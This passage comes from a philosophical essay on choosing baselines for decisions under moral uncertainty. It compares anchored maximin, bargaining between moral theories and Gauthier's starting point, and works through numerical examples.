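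Cohen's principle and anchored maximin with the status quo as its baseline differ most clearly where the status quo is unjust. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the pyramids but none to preserve slavery. Anchored maximin with this baseline keeps slavery whenever ending it would cause a loss under any hypothesis, such as one that values the monuments slaves build. Nebel thinks injustice and harm matter more than preservation in most cases, and he warns that people may use conservatism to rationalise a preference they already had.

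He also suggests using the status quo more directly as a reference point. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so that one outcome could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. The options might then have no consistent ranking. Suppose a committee is filling a vacant post, and every applicant is worse than some other applicant. The committee could still choose the one who most improves on leaving the post empty.

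This is how anchored maximin works, but it addresses a different problem. Each value hypothesis in the four-option example already ranks all the options consistently, and A, B or C could serve as the baseline as well as doing nothing could. Nebel presents the status quo baseline as worth considering, not as a solution to Temkin's problem.

### Where bargaining between moral theories starts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same choice when they pick a disagreement point for their negotiation between moral theories. One candidate they consider is doing nothing. Another combines the lowest score that each theory gives to any option, or to any efficient option. A third is a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

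The next table applies these to the four options, with equal credence in $u_1$ and $u_2$. The agent has to pick one of the four and can't randomise.

| Disagreement point | Value under $u_1$ | Value under $u_2$ | Choice by lowest gain | Choice by product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 20 | 4 | B | B |
| Lowest scores among all options | 20 | 2 | B | C |
| Lowest scores among efficient options | 24 | 2 | C | C |
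| Coin toss between A and B | 28 | 4 | A or C, each with a loss | None qualifies |

Baselines made up of the theories' lowest scores don't require anyone to name a default, but they depend on which options are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a philanthropist who is unsure whether animals matter morally. The scores below are theirs, and the products assume equal credence in the two theories.

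| Grant application | Score if all sentient creatures matter | Score if only humans matter | Product of gains without the rat study | Product of gains with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | **600** |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | **45** | 585 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

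Without the rat study, the lowest scores are 10 and 0, and the philanthropist funds disease eradication. Adding the study lowers the 10 to −50, and she funds cash transfers instead, even though she would never fund the study. Taking the lowest scores only from efficient options avoids this, because the rat study isn't efficient. That is a good reason to prefer this formula, but it is irrelevant to which starting point is fair to the theories.

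The choice of disagreement point can even make the Nash solution follow a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in ordinary morality and 1% in a theory on which insect suffering matters enormously. Helping people is 10 units better than helping insects under ordinary morality and 10 units worse under the other theory. If the disagreement point is 1 unit below the worse option under each theory, the Nash solution is to help people. If it is 2,000 units below the worse option under ordinary morality and still 1 unit below under the other theory, the solution is to help insects.

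This happens because both options are now a huge improvement under ordinary morality, so the further difference of 10 hardly affects the product. In a negotiation, someone with a lot to lose if talks fail is in a weak position, but it's hard to see why that should matter when nobody is negotiating.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to one version of maximising expected value across moral theories. In the published version, they call it an open question which is better.

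*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) starts the negotiation from a division of the agent's resources. Someone with $10,000 to give away and 70% credence in one theory would assign $7,000 to that theory and $3,000 to the other, and trades between the theories could then improve on spending the shares separately. This is a natural starting point for a charity budget, but it is harder to apply to a choice that can't be split, such as whether to build a dam. Setting shares equal to credence also involves a judgement about what each theory is owed, which a theory of moral uncertainty might be expected to justify.

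The philosopher David Gauthier tries to justify the starting point morally in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He imagines masters and slaves who bargain from their existing positions. The slaves agree to serve willingly if the masters stop coercing them, and both sides gain. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no good reason to keep an agreement they accepted only to escape it.

Suppose that under slavery the masters have 10 and the slaves 1, and that together they could produce 16 without coercion. If they split the gains over this baseline equally, as in Kalai's egalitarian solution, the masters get 12.5 and the slaves 3.5. If the baseline is instead a world without slavery, in which each side would have 4, they get 8 each.

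Gauthier lets people bring to the bargain only what they could have obtained without bettering themselves at others' expense. He decides whether one person has made another worse off by asking how the other would have fared if the first had been absent. Pushing someone into a river therefore makes him worse off, but failing to rescue a stranger who fell in doesn't, because the stranger would have drowned even if you hadn't been there. For an AI, the closest equivalent is the baseline in which it was never switched on.

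Gauthier's starting point gives the distinction between harming and failing to help a definite meaning, and it explains why some existing positions don't deserve protection. But it relies on a moral view to do this. A utilitarian thinks that failing to rescue a drowning stranger can be as bad as pushing him in. If utilitarianism is one of the hypotheses, a designer who adopts Gauthier's starting point has sided against it on this question before comparing any options.

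### Using more than one baseline

A designer who can't decide on a baseline could require the agent to consider several. If the agent takes the lowest gain over every baseline $b$ as well as every hypothesis, then under each hypothesis

$$\min_b\,\bigl[u_i(\pi) - u_i(b)\bigr] \;=\; u_i(\pi) - \max_b u_i(b).$$

For each hypothesis, the agent measures gains from whichever baseline is best under it. With N and A as baselines, the best is A under $u_1$ and N under $u_2$. The lowest gains are then −12 for N, −2 for A, −8 for B and −6 for C, so the agent chooses A. This result depends on which baselines the designer includes, since the agent chooses B when the baselines are N and B, and C when they are N and C.

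If a decision-maker tries to avoid judging which options to include in the baseline by including every available one, the rule becomes minimax regret, which doesn't guarantee a result at least as good as doing nothing.

She could instead assign probabilities to the baselines. If baseline $b$ has probability $q_b$, the expected gain under hypothesis $i$ is

$$u_i(\pi) - \sum_b q_b\,u_i(b).$$

This is the gain over a single baseline, a lottery that picks each $b$ with probability $q_b$. In the four-option example, let $q$ be the probability that A is the right baseline and $1-q$ the probability that N is. The agent chooses B if $q$ is below about 0.21, C if it is between 0.21 and 0.57, and A if it is higher. The designer must now choose $q$ instead of a baseline, and it isn't clear what evidence could show that one baseline is more likely than the other to be right. A baseline is a rule for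 making comparisons, so an agent can't observe whether it is correct.

Each hypothesis could also supply its own baseline. A libertarian theory might measure from what people have justly acquired, and an egalitarian theory from equal shares. Constants still cancel, but under a theory with a demanding baseline, almost every option counts as a loss, so that theory supplies the minimum more often and has more influence over the choice.

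Trying several baselines is a useful way to check which conclusions depend on them. B is better than doing nothing (N) under both $u_1$ and $u_2$, and subtracting the same baseline from both options doesn't change that, so B's lowest gain is always higher than N's. Designers who disagree about the baseline can therefore still agree that the agent shouldn't do nothing. The same reasoning can't settle the choice among A, B and C, because switching between any two of them is better under one hypothesis and worse under the other.
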